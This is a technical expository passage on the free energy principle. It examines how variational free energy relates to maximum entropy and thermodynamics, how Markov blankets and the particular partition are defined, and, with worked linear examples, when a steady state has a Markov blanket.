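The energy–entropy split connects free energy to the older principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose, among all distributions that agree with what one has measured, the one with the greatest entropy. Sebastian Gottwald and Daniel Braun, in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, explain it with dice. Suppose that many throws of a die gave an average of 2 and nobody recorded the individual results. Many sets of frequencies have that average, but some can arise in far more ways than others, and the set that can arise in the most ways has the greatest entropy. That set gives the faces from one to six probabilities of about 0.48, 0.25, 0.14, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.02, each about 0.53 times the one before.

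This pattern of constant ratios is the Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with energy (here, the number of dots). It minimises the average energy minus 1/β times the entropy, where β sets how much energy counts relative to entropy. In the two-state example, a very large β gives a belief close to the lowest-energy one, (1, 0), and a β near zero gives a belief close to the most uncertain one, (0.5, 0.5). Variational free energy is the case β = 1, and the posterior minimises it.

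Gottwald and Braun nevertheless keep this "free energy from constraints" separate from variational free energy, because the first is meant to find the least biased distribution given a measured average, while the second is meant to apply Bayes' rule to a complete generative model with little computation. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022) argue in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* that the two problems are equivalent. They reverse the sign of F and interpret the result as the entropy of the belief under the constraint that the average surprisal of the external states, given the particle's states, must not exceed the surprisal of the particle's states.

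The algebra shows that minimising F is maximising an entropy minus a penalty, but the constraint as stated does not single out the posterior. In the two-state example (with the sensory state standing in for the particle's states), the constraint's limit would be 0.693. The most uncertain belief within that limit is (0.66, 0.34), whereas the posterior is (0.8, 0.2). To give the posterior, the limit would have to be 0.500, which is the posterior's own entropy and can't be known without already having done the inference. The equivalence therefore holds for the mathematical form, with the weight on the penalty fixed at 1. It does not mean that a particle could start from a measured constraint and arrive at the posterior, as a physicist can derive the distribution of a gas over its states from its average energy.

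### Thermodynamic free energy

The energy–entropy split also gives variational free energy its name. Helmholtz's free energy is E − TS, where E is the energy of a physical system, T its temperature and S its thermodynamic entropy. At constant temperature and volume, it limits the work one can extract. Molecules all moving to the left in a box could drive a turbine, but when the same energy is spread over random motion, only part of it is usable, and the TS term accounts for the rest.

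In variational free energy, the energy is a negative log probability, which is not measured in joules, and the entropy is that of a belief about external states. Warming the bacterium by one degree changes the thermodynamic entropy of its molecules, but F stays the same unless the belief, the model or the receptor changes. Replacing the belief (1, 0) with (0.8, 0.2) raises the belief's entropy from 0 to 0.500, but this change alone does not determine whether the entropy of the molecules rises or falls.

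In a section he calls speculative, Kenny describes a case in which variational and thermodynamic free energy do coincide. Suppose the unknowns in the model are the microscopic states of a population of neurons, the population's thermal equilibrium is the generative model, and outside stimulation holds the sensory neurons fixed. The variational free energy is then the population's thermodynamic free energy minus its equilibrium value, in units of the thermal energy k_B T (Boltzmann's constant times the temperature). By the second law of thermodynamics, it falls as the population relaxes and gives off heat, so this relaxation performs the inference. But this requires the belief to be the physical distribution of the neurons' states. In the free energy principle, the belief is about states outside the particle, and the internal states only label it.

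### From complexity to metabolic cost

Friston and colleagues claim a practical link between the two kinds of free energy, writing in a figure caption that minimising complexity "enables thermodynamic and metabolic efficiency via Landauer's principle". Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, which at body temperature is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The argument is that changing a belief means rewriting whatever stores it, that complexity measures the amount of rewriting, and that a creature with less complex beliefs can therefore run on less energy. On this reading, the update from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2), with a complexity of 0.193, would take at least 8 × 10⁻²² joules.

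This is exactly right in one arrangement, which resembles Kenny's. If a memory left alone relaxes to the prior as its thermal equilibrium, and its physical distribution is the belief q, then the least work needed to push it from the prior to q is k_B T times the complexity. The general claim requires something similar to hold for brains and cells, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

Landauer's limit on energy use applies to erasure. *BEDS* (2026), a paper on inference under energy constraints, cites Charles Bennett's result that reversible computation can avoid that energy use, and derives a different energy requirement, for maintaining information against dissipation. Complexity is also a poor measure of how many bits are erased. It was 0.223 when the bacterium's belief spread out from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), but that number doesn't determine whether the memory's own entropy rose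 or fell.

Total complexity also depends on how the updates are grouped. Suppose the bacterium starts at (0.5, 0.5) and the receptor reads "on" and then "off". If it updates after each reading, the complexities are 0.193 and 0.223, a total of 0.416. If it waits and uses both readings together, its belief does not change and the complexity is zero. The energy used could well depend on the route in this way, but then complexity measured from start to finish will not predict it. Hyland and Albarracin cite a thermodynamic result that explicitly depends on the route. If a system moves through K intermediate equilibrium steps, the entropy it produces is at least L²/2K, where L is the length of the path. Doubling the number of steps halves this minimum, so gradual changes can produce less entropy than sudden ones. Hyland and Albarracin add that it is unclear how much thermodynamics contributes to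 people's reluctance to change their minds.

Another problem is that Landauer's limit is very small. A human brain uses about 20 watts, which at that limit would be enough to erase nearly 7 × 10²¹ bits every second. *A Rosetta Stone Hypothesis for Neurophenomenology* (2024), a proposal for relating theories of the brain to reported experience, accepts that organisms operate far above the theoretical minimum. It predicts only that longer paths of belief go with higher metabolic energy use, up to an unknown efficiency factor. It suggests measuring people's sense of effort during a task, inferring how their beliefs changed, and testing whether the length of the path, the complexity or the energy the brain used best predicts the effort. If complexity did no better than the others, this would count against the metabolic reading without affecting the mathematics of the split.

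Lowering free energy can raise complexity. In the two-state example, moving from the prior to the posterior lowers F from 0.916 to 0.693 but raises complexity from 0 to 0.193. So even if each unit of complexity used a fixed amount of resources, never updating would use the least. Minimising free energy does guarantee the least complexity for the accuracy achieved, so the efficiency claim makes sense only for a creature that needs that accuracy for some other reason.

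*The thermodynamics of prediction* (2012) offers a better-founded connection between inference and energy, and it does not use complexity. It refines Landauer's principle for systems away from equilibrium and shows that any system with memory must predict, at least implicitly, to approach the greatest possible energetic efficiency. A system that wastes energy need not predict anything. Molecular machines may come close to meeting the efficiency condition, since the paper cites some that approach 100 per cent efficiency. A whole animal runs far from the limit, so the theorem does not establish how much its metabolism depends on the quality of its predictions.

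## Markov blankets and the four kinds of state

Defining free energy requires separating external states, which the belief q is about, from the states of the thing itself. The free energy principle makes this separation with a Markov blanket, a concept that Friston took from the statistics of networks and applied to physical systems that change over time. The term acquired three meanings in the process, and some of the arguments about the principle depend on which one an author means.

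### Blankets in a directed graph

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for Bayesian networks. Arrows in a Bayesian network run from each variable to the variables whose probabilities depend directly on it, and following them never leads back to the starting point. A variable's parents are the variables that point to it, and its children are the variables it points to. Its Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Once we know their values, the rest of the network gives no further information about the variable.

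The children's other parents look out of place in this list, since they may have no connection with the variable itself. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, discuss a network for the knee-jerk reflex that shows why they belong. Neurons in the spinal cord make the leg kick, and they fire if a doctor's hammer hits the tendon or if the patient's brain sends a command. Suppose that each of these happens one time in ten, independently, and that nothing else makes the neurons fire. If the neurons fired, the probability of a hammer blow is 0.1/0.19 = 0.53. If we then learn that the brain sent a command, it falls back to 0.1. The two causes were independent, but knowing their common effect makes each informative about the other. To separate the brain's command from everything else, we therefore have to know about the hammer as well. (In the chemical simulation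 behind *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, the flux across a spot's edge is a common effect of this kind, because it depends on concentrations on both sides.)

A Markov blanket can contain more variables than it needs. In the chain A → B → C → D, B alone separates A from the rest, and so do B and C together. The smallest blanket is called the **Markov boundary**, though papers on the free energy principle often call it a Markov blanket.

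Statisticians use Markov blankets to save computation when they minimise free energy one unknown at a time. In an example from Bruineberg and colleagues, a network has 18 unknowns, and updating one of them requires averaging over the six in its blanket instead of all 17 others.

### The particular partition

Friston applied the idea to systems that obey an equation of motion with noise. Friston and colleagues sort the states into four groups by requiring the flow to have this form:

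η̇ = f_η(η, s, a) + ω_η

ṡ = f_s(η, s, a) + ω_s

ȧ = f_a(s, a, μ) + ω_a

μ̇ = f_μ(s, a, μ) + ω_μ

The fluctuations in the four groups are independent of one another. This is called the **particular partition** because it defines a particle. The brackets list the groups that each group's flow may depend on, so a group missing from the brackets does not directly affect that flow. Each row of this table lists the groups that one group may influence directly.

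| Influence of | on external | on sensory | on active | on internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | yes | yes | no | no |
| Sensory | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Active | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Internal | no | no | yes | yes |

Friston and colleagues illustrate the partition with a single cell. The internal states are those of the cell's interior, and the sensory states are those of its surface membrane. The active states are those of the actin filaments of the cytoskeleton, protein fibres that lie just under the membrane and push on it. The external states are those of everything outside the cell.

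An influence can pass from the external states to the internal states and back without breaking the rules of the Markov blanket. A sugar molecule binds to a receptor in the membrane, and the receptor changes the chemistry of the interior. This chemistry makes the filaments grow, the filaments push the membrane outwards, and the membrane displaces the surrounding fluid. The filaments never touch the fluid, so the cell acts on its surroundings through its sensory states. Friston and colleagues point out that much biological action works this way, since muscles lie beneath the skin.

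The partition sorts variables, which do not always match the parts a biologist would name. Bacteria adapt to the prevailing level of sugar by chemically modifying their own receptors from the inside. Internal states may not influence sensory states directly, so the enzymes that modify the receptors have to count as active states, even though they act on the receptors and not on the outside world. "Active" here means only that external states do not directly influence the variable.

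### Why the blanket has two parts

Friston and colleagues say that the four-way partition is the smallest that allows one-way influences to and from the blanket without destroying the independence of inside and outside. If a blanket had only one kind of state, and its variables depended on the outside but not the inside, the thing could sense but not act, while if they depended on the inside but not the outside, it could act but not sense. If a single variable depended on both, it would be a common effect, like the spinal neurons. Knowing how that variable had changed would make the inside informative about the outside, which a blanket is supposed to prevent. So each blanket variable may depend directly on only one side, and a thing that both senses and acts needs a blanket with two kinds of state.

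The division also matters because the physics papers define free energy as a function of the particular states alone. The flow of the active and internal states also depends only on the particular states, so it is at least possible to write that flow in terms of free energy. If external states moved a cell's filaments directly, the filaments' motion would depend on variables that are not in the free energy function.

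The labels can still give odd results. Suppose the internal state in the knee-jerk network is the command from the patient's brain. Its child, the firing of the spinal neurons, is then an active state. The hammer is another parent of that child, so it is in the blanket. Because it depends on the doctor's intention, which is external, it counts as a sensory state of the patient. Bruineberg and colleagues also show that published definitions differ on such cases. Friston's 2013 paper sorts blanket states by whether they are children of external states. Several later papers call the parents of internal states sensory and the children active, without mentioning the children's other parents.

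A more detailed network would put the tendon and a sensory nerve between the hammer and the neurons, leaving the hammer outside the blanket. But this supports the main point of Bruineberg and colleagues, that the blanket's location depends on how much detail the modeller includes in the network.

### Three notions with one name

| Notion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Independence at an instant | Given the present blanket state, the present internal and external states are independent: p(η, μ given s, a) = p(η given s, a) × p(μ given s, a) |
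| Influence pattern | The flow has the form of the particular partition |
| Independence of histories | Given the starting state and the whole history of the blanket, the internal and external histories are independent |

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, noticed that Friston's 2013 paper formalised the blanket as an influence pattern, while later papers used independence at an instant. They proved that neither implies the other. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, avoid the confusion by using "Markov blanket" only for independence at an instant and calling the influence pattern a "perception-action interface". They compare this to the difference between brain regions connected by nerve fibres and brain regions whose activity is correlated.

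The influence pattern does guarantee independence of histories, and the proof is short if we let time pass in small steps. Writing x′ for the state one step after x, the probability of a step is

p(x′ | x) = p(η′ | η, s, a) × p(s′ | η, s, a) × p(a′ | s, a, μ) × p(μ′ | s, a, μ)

The first two factors do not contain μ, and the last two do not contain η. The probability of a whole history, given its starting state, is the product of these factors over all the steps. If we hold the histories of s and a fixed, this product splits into a part that depends only on the external history and a part that depends only on the internal history, so the two histories are independent. Friston and colleagues prove the same for continuous time. They take this independence as a necessary and sufficient condition for a thing to exist, in the sense of being distinguishable from everything else.

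The proof also shows why the two kinds of blanket state matter. The internal and external histories are independent given the blanket's history if each blanket variable depends on only one side, as in the particular partition. With a single blanket group b, whose flow may depend on both sides at once, the factor for b′ contains both internal and external states, and the product does not split. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, use such a group and state that independence of histories follows. Their intuition is that a known blanket history acts as a known driving force on two separate systems, but that history is also evidence about the states that influenced it.

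### Why cycles break the graph rule

Pearl's rule applies only to networks without closed paths, but a cell and its surroundings form a loop. The outside affects the membrane, which affects the interior, which affects the filaments, which affect the outside again. Every state also influences its own future. Aguilera and colleagues show that applying Pearl's rule to a single diagram with these loops may give a set that fails to separate inside from outside.

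We can remove the closed paths by drawing a separate copy of every variable for each moment, with arrows that run only forwards in time. The rule then works again. Applied to the whole internal history, it gives the earlier sensory and active states (the parents), the later active states (the children) and no external states. The blanket therefore consists of the whole history of s and a, not just their present values.

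The bacterium in the two-state example, whose receptor is right 80 per cent of the time, illustrates this. Suppose that the water stays the same over two readings and that the receptor's errors are independent. The bacterium has one internal state, a memory that holds the previous reading. The water influences only the receptor, and the receptor influences the memory, so the influence pattern has the required form. If the receptor is on now, the probability of rich water is 0.8. It rises to 0.94 if the memory shows that the previous reading was "on" and falls to 0.5 if it was "off". The internal state therefore carries information about the water that the present blanket state does not, although it adds nothing if we know both readings.

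Action produces the same effect. Suppose a cell's pump has just expelled a burst of salt and stopped. The burst left the interior low in salt and the nearby fluid high in salt, but the pump's present state ("stopped") does not record it. An observer who knew only that state could still learn about the outside by examining the inside.

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, argue more generally that there is rarely any reason to expect internal and external states to be independent given the present sensory and active states, and often reason to expect the opposite, but that under mild assumptions they are independent given the history of those states. Aguilera and Buckley (2022) likewise trace the intuition behind blankets to networks without loops or time, and think that the recurrent interactions of living systems make instantaneous blankets highly unusual.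 The bacterium supports both papers, because organisms ordinarily keep a trace of past sensations. Independence at an instant therefore requires special conditions beyond the influence pattern, which is enough for independence given histories.

### Many blankets, and two sides to each

A system usually has many Markov blankets. Pearl's rule gives the blanket of a variable that someone has already chosen, and Bruineberg and colleagues show that choosing a neighbouring variable as "internal" gives a different blanket in the same network. Friston's 2013 simulation of particles in a "primordial soup" also depended on such a choice. Friston chose the number eight, labelled the eight most densely coupled particles internal, and then traced their blanket.

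Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, instead define blankets as summaries of the dynamically relevant parts of the exchange between two interacting processes. Their construction needs no steady state. They prove that every random process divided into two parts has such a blanket, so having one does not distinguish a thing from an arbitrary part of a system. They therefore treat the usefulness of the description as a matter of degree that depends on how far the two parts form an integrated whole.

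The particular partition is also symmetric. If we swap η with μ and s with a, the four flow equations keep the same form, so they don't identify which side is the organism. The cell's active states then become the sensory states of its surroundings, and the pond becomes a thing with the cell as its environment.

Friston and colleagues impose one further condition that does break the symmetry, although they introduce it for a different reason. In its straightforward form, their reading of internal states as beliefs requires a particle to have fewer sensory states than either active or internal states. Swapping the two sides exchanges sensory and active states, so the cell and the pond cannot both meet the condition. But the numbers depend on how many variables a modeller uses to describe the membrane and the filaments, so the condition is a weak basis for deciding which side is the organism.

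### Blankets that move

A fixed partition assigns each variable to one group permanently. This works for a stone, but a cell replaces its molecules, and a flame consists of different gas at every moment. In his 2013 paper, Friston accordingly denied that a candle flame has a blanket. Beck and Ramstead reply that his view assumes a blanket must stay attached to the same matter. For a flame travelling along a stationary fuse, they define the boundary as the moving point that separates burned from unburned fuse, where the temperature equals the ignition temperature.

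Beck and Ramstead argue that fixed blankets are too restrictive, because they exclude a flame moving along a fuse, and not restrictive enough, because they admit any connected segment of the fuse as a thing, whether or not it is burning. Allowing blankets to move solves the first problem but worsens the second, because the number of possible blankets grows enormously. They therefore add a principle of parsimony, preferring the partition that gives the simplest description of the whole system's behaviour. They acknowledge that this requires them to "step outside of the logic of the FEP itself".

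The method fits a statistical model to measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature, fuel and oxygen at each point along the fuse. The unknowns are a small number of large-scale variables for the environment, the boundary and the object, and a label for every element at every moment. The label assigns the element to one of these three groups and so determines which large-scale variables explain its measurements. As the flame passes, a point on the fuse can change from environment to boundary to object and back again. The model gives zero probability to a direct change between environment and object, so an element must be labelled as boundary in between.

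Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, who adapts the method to product design, sets out the rule for the large-scale variables as a matrix, in which row and column give the group affected and the group that affects it:

| | Environment | Boundary | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | free | free | 0 |
| Boundary | free | free | free |
| Object | 0 | free | free |

The two zeros rule out direct influence between environment and object, but they allow a single boundary variable to depend on both. The algorithm therefore looks for a weaker condition than a particular partition, and this condition does not by itself guarantee independent histories.

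The fitting procedure alternates between estimating the labels given the large-scale variables and estimating the large-scale variables given the labels, then updates the model's parameters. It does this by minimising the variational free energy of the scientist's beliefs about the system, not of the system's own beliefs. Free energy penalises needless complexity, so the procedure favours simple descriptions. Possati objects that the statistically simplest boundary may not be the useful one. His version adds requirements for the functions that a product must perform, and when the data are weak these requirements largely determine the boundary that the algorithm finds.

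Beck and Ramstead list two limitations of their version. It uses linear dynamics, so it treats any nonlinear behaviour as noise. Its labels also change at rates that do not depend on the large-scale variables, so without new data they drift towards being equally likely. For these reasons, they say, the method can divide up a system but not predict its behaviour.

They also define two objects as being of the same type if their blankets' histories have the same probability distribution, whatever is inside the blankets. Two cells with different internal chemistry would count as the same type if their membranes and filaments behaved in statistically the same way over time. One can use that distribution to calculate how an object's active states respond to its past sensory states, which is called its policy in reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards).

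Beck and Ramstead call this strong equivalence. In weak equivalence, only the steady-state statistics of the blankets agree. For example, suppose one receptor switches between on and off with probability 0.5 at each step, and another with probability 0.01. Both are on half the time in the long run, so they are weakly equivalent. They are not strongly equivalent, because the first switches every two steps on average and the second every hundred.

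The distribution of blanket histories also depends on the surroundings, because the blanket responds to both internal and external states. Beck and Ramstead accept that this makes their types specific to an environment. Two identical bacteria could belong to different types if one lived in a steady stream and the other in a pond whose sugar level kept changing, although a biologist would say they were the same type of organism in two places.

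## When a steady state has a Markov blanket

A particular partition makes the histories of internal and external states independent, given the history of the blanket. The steady-state version of the free energy principle instead requires internal and external states to be independent at a single moment, given the blanket state at that moment. The partition guarantees this only under further conditions, although Friston's 2019 monograph claimed that the partition was enough. Much of the technical dispute about the principle concerns how often real systems meet those conditions.

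### The steady-state density

If many copies of the bead are in the weak trap, where the flow is −0.5x and Γ is 0.5, their density at any point changes for two reasons. The flow carries beads towards the centre, and the fluctuations kick them at random in both directions. Because crowded places have more beads to lose, the kicks move beads, on balance, from crowded places to sparse ones. The Fokker–Planck equation adds the two effects to give the rate at which the density changes at each point. A steady-state density is one for which this rate is zero everywhere.

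For the bead, this is the bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At x = 2, the flow carries beads inwards at a speed of 1. On balance, the kicks move them outwards at a speed of Γ times the slope of the surprisal, or 0.5 × 2 = 1. The two movements cancel, so the density there stays the same, although every bead keeps moving.

Friston and colleagues want a steady-state density because they define a thing by conditional independencies, which are properties of a probability density. If the density kept changing, the thing might exist only for an instant. They therefore restrict the steady-state argument to systems that settle into a characteristic set of states from any starting point.

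### Splitting the flow

The flow of any system with a steady-state density can be written as

f(x) = −Γ∇ℑ(x) + Q(x)∇ℑ(x) − Λ(x)

Here ℑ(x) = −ln p(x) is the surprisal of a state under the steady-state density, and its gradient ∇ℑ points in the direction of fastest increase in surprisal. Researchers call this way of splitting the flow the Helmholtz decomposition.

The term −Γ∇ℑ moves the state toward lower surprisal. It grows with the size of the fluctuations because it has to offset the spreading they cause. The term Q∇ℑ is the solenoidal flow. Q is antisymmetric (transposing it changes the sign of every entry), so this flow is perpendicular to the gradient and follows the contours of equal surprisal.

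Suppose the bead moves in a plane, with Γ = 1 and surprisal (x² + y²)/2 plus a constant. If Q has entries q and −q off the diagonal, the flow is (−x + qy, −y − qx). This flow carries the bead straight to the centre when q = 0 and in a spiral when q = 5. The steady-state density is the same Gaussian in both cases, so the density alone does not determine the flow. A system with circulation is out of equilibrium, because a film of it played backwards would show the bead circling in the opposite direction.

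The last term, Λ, corrects for circulation that varies from place to place. Without it, uneven circulation would carry more probability into some regions than out of them. *Stochastic Chaos and Markov Blankets* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2021) calls it a "housekeeping" term. It is zero when Q and Γ are constant, as they are in linear systems, whose flow is a fixed matrix times the state.

### Independence as a zero second derivative

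If η and μ are independent given b, the density factorises, and the surprisal is a sum:

ℑ(η, b, μ) = ℑ(η | b) + ℑ(μ | b) + ℑ(b)

No term in the surprisal contains both η and μ, so differentiating it with respect to η and then μ gives zero. Conversely, if this mixed derivative is zero everywhere, the surprisal is the sum of a function that doesn't depend on μ and one that doesn't depend on η, so the density factorises. Independence given the blanket is therefore equivalent to H_ημ = 0 everywhere, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the surprisal.

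The mixed derivative of the surprisal with respect to η and μ must be zero at every point. If η²μ² is the only term that contains both variables, this derivative is 4ημ, which is zero only where η or μ is zero, so the condition fails. For a Gaussian density, the Hessian of the surprisal is the same at every point and equals the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it is enough to check the one entry for η and μ.

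### From missing influence to independence

The influence of one state on another is the rate at which the flow of the second changes with the first. Write J_ημ for the influence of μ on η. If Q and Γ are constant and the fluctuations in different states are independent, differentiating the decomposition gives

J_ημ = −Γ_η H_ημ + Σ Q_ηi H_iμ, summed over all states i

In a particular partition, J_ημ is zero. Friston and colleagues define "sparse coupling" as the case in which every term on the right is zero too. Since Γ_η is positive, H_ημ must then be zero, which gives the Markov blanket. When Q varies with the state, the equation has extra terms containing derivatives of Q, and Friston and colleagues require these to be zero as well.

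The zero on the left, however, requires only that the terms on the right add up to zero. A footnote in the paper excludes "edge cases, in which some non-zero terms cancel" from the definition. The argument is valid with this exclusion, but it applies widely only if cancellation is unusual, and very simple systems show that it is not.

### A shared driver

Let b be the outdoor temperature, and let η and μ be the temperatures of two unheated houses, each measured from its long-run average. We treat one house as the inside and the other as the outside.

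ḃ = −b + ω_b

η̇ = −η + b + ω_η

μ̇ = −μ + b + ω_μ

The fluctuations are independent and have covariance 2, so Γ = 1 for each state. Neither house affects the other or the weather. These influences fit the particular partition. The state b can count as either sensory or active, because *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* allows either set to be empty.

At steady state the variances and covariances are constant, so we can find them by setting their rates of change to zero. The variance of b satisfies −2 var(b) + 2 = 0, so it is 1. The covariance of b with either house satisfies −2 cov + var(b) = 0, so it is 0.5. The variance of each house satisfies −2 var + 2 × 0.5 + 2 = 0, so it is 1.5. The covariance of the two houses satisfies −2 cov + 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so it is 0.5.

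Conditioning on b reduces the covariance between the houses to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5/1 = 0.25 and the variance of each to 1.25, which leaves a partial correlation of 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The houses stay correlated because each still reflects earlier weather, the same effect of memory as in the bacterium example.

Inverting the covariance matrix gives H_ημ = −1/6 and H_bμ = −1/3. The only solenoidal entry that matters is Q_ηb = 1/2. The influence of one house on the other is then

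J_ημ = −1 × (−1/6) + 1/2 × (−1/3) = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0

The footnote excludes these cancelling terms, but they arise without tuning. If the weather acts on the houses with strength c instead of 1, the terms still cancel, and the partial correlation is c²/(4 + c²).

Exact cancellation would be an unlikely coincidence if someone chose Q and H separately, but a physicist normally starts with the influences, and Q and H follow from them. If the houses have no effect on each other, the terms must add up to zero, whatever their individual sizes.

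### Balanced coupling

Now suppose the three states are the temperatures of three rooms in a row, and heat passes through the walls equally in both directions.

η̇ = −η + 0.5b + ω_η

ḃ = −b + 0.5η + 0.5μ + ω_b

μ̇ = −μ + 0.5b + ω_μ

The influences are symmetric, so there is no circulation (Q is zero) and the Hessian is the influence matrix with its sign reversed. The Hessian has 1 on the diagonal, −0.5 between neighbouring rooms, and 0 between the end rooms, so the end rooms are exactly independent given the middle one.

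| | Shared driver | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of η and of μ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Variance of b | 1 | 2 |
| Covariance of b with η and with μ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Covariance of η with μ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation of η with μ | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Partial correlation given b | 0.2 | 0 |

Measurements of η and μ alone can't distinguish the two systems. The end rooms' states also depend on the middle room's past, which raises their partial correlation. But the middle room is a common effect of both end rooms, like the spinal neurons in the knee-jerk network, and conditioning on a common effect lowers the correlation. With symmetric walls, the two contributions cancel exactly.

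The three rooms do not form a particular partition. Both end rooms influence b, so b is neither sensory nor active, and the histories of the end rooms are not independent given the history of b. The houses have the influences that a particular partition requires, and their histories are conditionally independent, but their states at a single instant have no Markov blanket.

### Neither condition implies the other

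Biehl and colleagues used linear systems with one state in each of the four groups to show that the partition does not guarantee conditional independence. In one system, every influence that the partition allows has strength −2/3, and internal and external states have a partial correlation of about 0.15 given the blanket. They then varied one influence strength in a family of such systems and found conditional independence only at a few isolated values.

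In their other counterexample, the ordinary influences have strength −0.5, and the four influences that the partition forbids, including the direct ones between inside and outside, all have the same strength, which rounds to −0.08. At the unrounded value, internal and external states are independent given the blanket. An exact blanket in the steady-state density is therefore no evidence that inside and outside do not act on each other directly.

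An earlier attempt to secure the blanket had assumed that there is no solenoidal coupling between the four groups of states. That does repair the argument, but at a price. Without such coupling, J_uv is (Q_uu − Γ_u)H_uv and J_vu is (Q_vv − Γ_v)H_vu. The Hessian is symmetric, so any two groups influence each other in both directions or not at all. The partition forbids external states from influencing active ones, so active states can no longer influence external ones. Likewise, sensory states can no longer influence internal ones. What remains is a chain:

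external ↔ sensory ↔ active ↔ internal

Biehl and colleagues doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names when sensory states influence internal states only through active states. Their version of the extra condition does not strictly imply this restriction, because it permits circulation between sensory and active states, which can let a sensory state influence an internal one directly. The restriction does follow if that circulation is also absent, as it was in the paper they were criticising.

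*Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* defends the chain as a natural arrangement that may be common wherever forces act over short distances, as in a cell with filaments under its membrane. The example is reasonable for mechanical forces, but many signalling molecules travel from the membrane to the interior without involving the filaments.

### How narrow the admissible range is

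Aguilera and colleagues asked how often linear systems satisfy the requirements. They studied systems in which every state decays at the same rate, all fluctuations have the same size, and states influence each other weakly. These assumptions let them expand the Hessian in powers of the coupling strength and find the entry that links internal and external states.

To first order in the coupling, that entry is zero, so very weakly coupled systems have approximate blankets. To second order, with Γ = 1, each blanket state that directly influences both sides contributes −1/4 times the product of its two influences. In the houses example this gives −c²/4, while the exact value is −(c²/4)/(1 + c²/2). The general expansion also has a positive contribution from blanket states that both sides influence, which balanced the memory effect in the three rooms. The particular partition rules out such states,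 so it removes the term that could have restored independence.

Weak coupling makes the houses nearly independent, but it does not make the weather a blanket that screens one from the other. If the weather acts on the houses with strength 0.1, their correlation is only 0.005, and their partial correlation given the weather is 0.0025. Knowing the weather removes only half of this small dependence, and the other half remains however weak the coupling becomes.

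A chain with symmetric influences between its groups does better, and so does a one-way loop in which the outside drives the sensory states, these drive the internal states, these drive the active states, and these drive the outside. No blanket state influences both sides, so the second-order term vanishes. If the loop has one state in each group and all four links have the same strength, say 0.5, the blanket is exact, even though the system circulates and is far from symmetric. The blanket is generally not exact when the links are unequal. If the active state stops affecting the outside and the other links stay at 0.5, the outside and the internal state have a partial correlation of −0.003 given the blanket. This is small compared with their overall correlation of 0.06, so a loop of this kind has a good approximate blanket.

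The later steps of the principle also require restrictions on solenoidal flow, which are harder to satisfy. To first order, the solenoidal coupling between active and external states is proportional to the influence of the active states on the external ones. It disappears only if that influence does, and that is the case of the chain again. Aguilera and colleagues conclude that the requirements hold only in a "very narrow space of parameters" and exclude the asymmetric exchanges through which organisms differ from their surroundings.

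A simple count suggests that exact blankets are rare. With one state in each group, the partition allows twelve influences, including the effect of each state on itself. Requiring internal and external states to be independent given the blanket adds an equation that these twelve numbers must satisfy, so the systems with an exact blanket form an eleven-dimensional surface in a twelve-dimensional space. A system drawn from any smooth distribution over that space has probability zero of lying on the surface. The count does not measure how far typical systems are from the surface, and the expansion applies only to weak couplings.

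### Conditions that guarantee a blanket

Friston, Da Costa and Parr concede in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that Biehl and colleagues' observation about the two conditions is "generally true". They reply that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both, and that early formulations failed to say so. They then say the partition is sufficient if there is also no solenoidal coupling between autonomous states (active and internal) and the others (external and sensory). Circulation within each pair is allowed, as in the rhythms that drive breathing or an eardrum vibrating with the air.

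For a linear system under these conditions, the influence of μ on the pair (η, s) is the matrix Q − Γ for that pair times the column (H_ημ, H_sμ). In this partition, μ influences neither η nor s, so the product is zero. Because Γ is positive, Q − Γ can't turn a non-zero column into zero, so H_ημ and H_sμ are both zero.

The following system meets the conditions, again with fluctuations of covariance 2:

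η̇ = −0.5η − 0.5s + 0.5a + ω_η

ṡ = 1.5η − 1.5s + 0.5a + ω_s

ȧ = 0.5s − 1.5a + 1.5μ + ω_a

μ̇ = 0.5s − 0.5a − 0.5μ + ω_μ

In this example, the active state a directly influences the external state η, and the sensory state s directly influences the internal state μ, so the influences do not form a chain. The Hessian has 1 on the diagonal, −0.5 between neighbours in the order η, s, a, μ, and 0 elsewhere. The internal and external states have a correlation of 0.25, which falls to zero given s and a. A blanket with circulation therefore need not cut the sensory state off from the internal state.

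The conditions are still demanding. In the example, the sensory and active states influence each other with the same strength, 0.5, because with one state in each group and equal fluctuations, both influences must equal −H_sa. If the fluctuations differ in size, the influences must be in the same ratio as the fluctuations. A system in which the sensor drives the motor but the motor has no direct effect on the sensor can't meet the conditions. The one-way loop with equal links is such a system, yet it has an exact blanket, so the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

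The same paper uses a mercury thermometer as an example. The external state is the surrounding temperature, the sensory state is the temperature of the mercury in the bulb, the active state is the volume of the mercury, and the internal state is the height of the column. Once we know the volume, the surrounding temperature adds nothing to our knowledge of the height. This is right because the volume fixes the height at once. The column has no memory of its own, whereas organisms usually do.

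### Sparse interactions

Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, replied to Aguilera and colleagues with an exact criterion for systems with a bell-curve steady state. If μ does not influence η, the two are independent given the rest exactly when

Σ Q_ηi H_iμ = 0, summed over every state i except η

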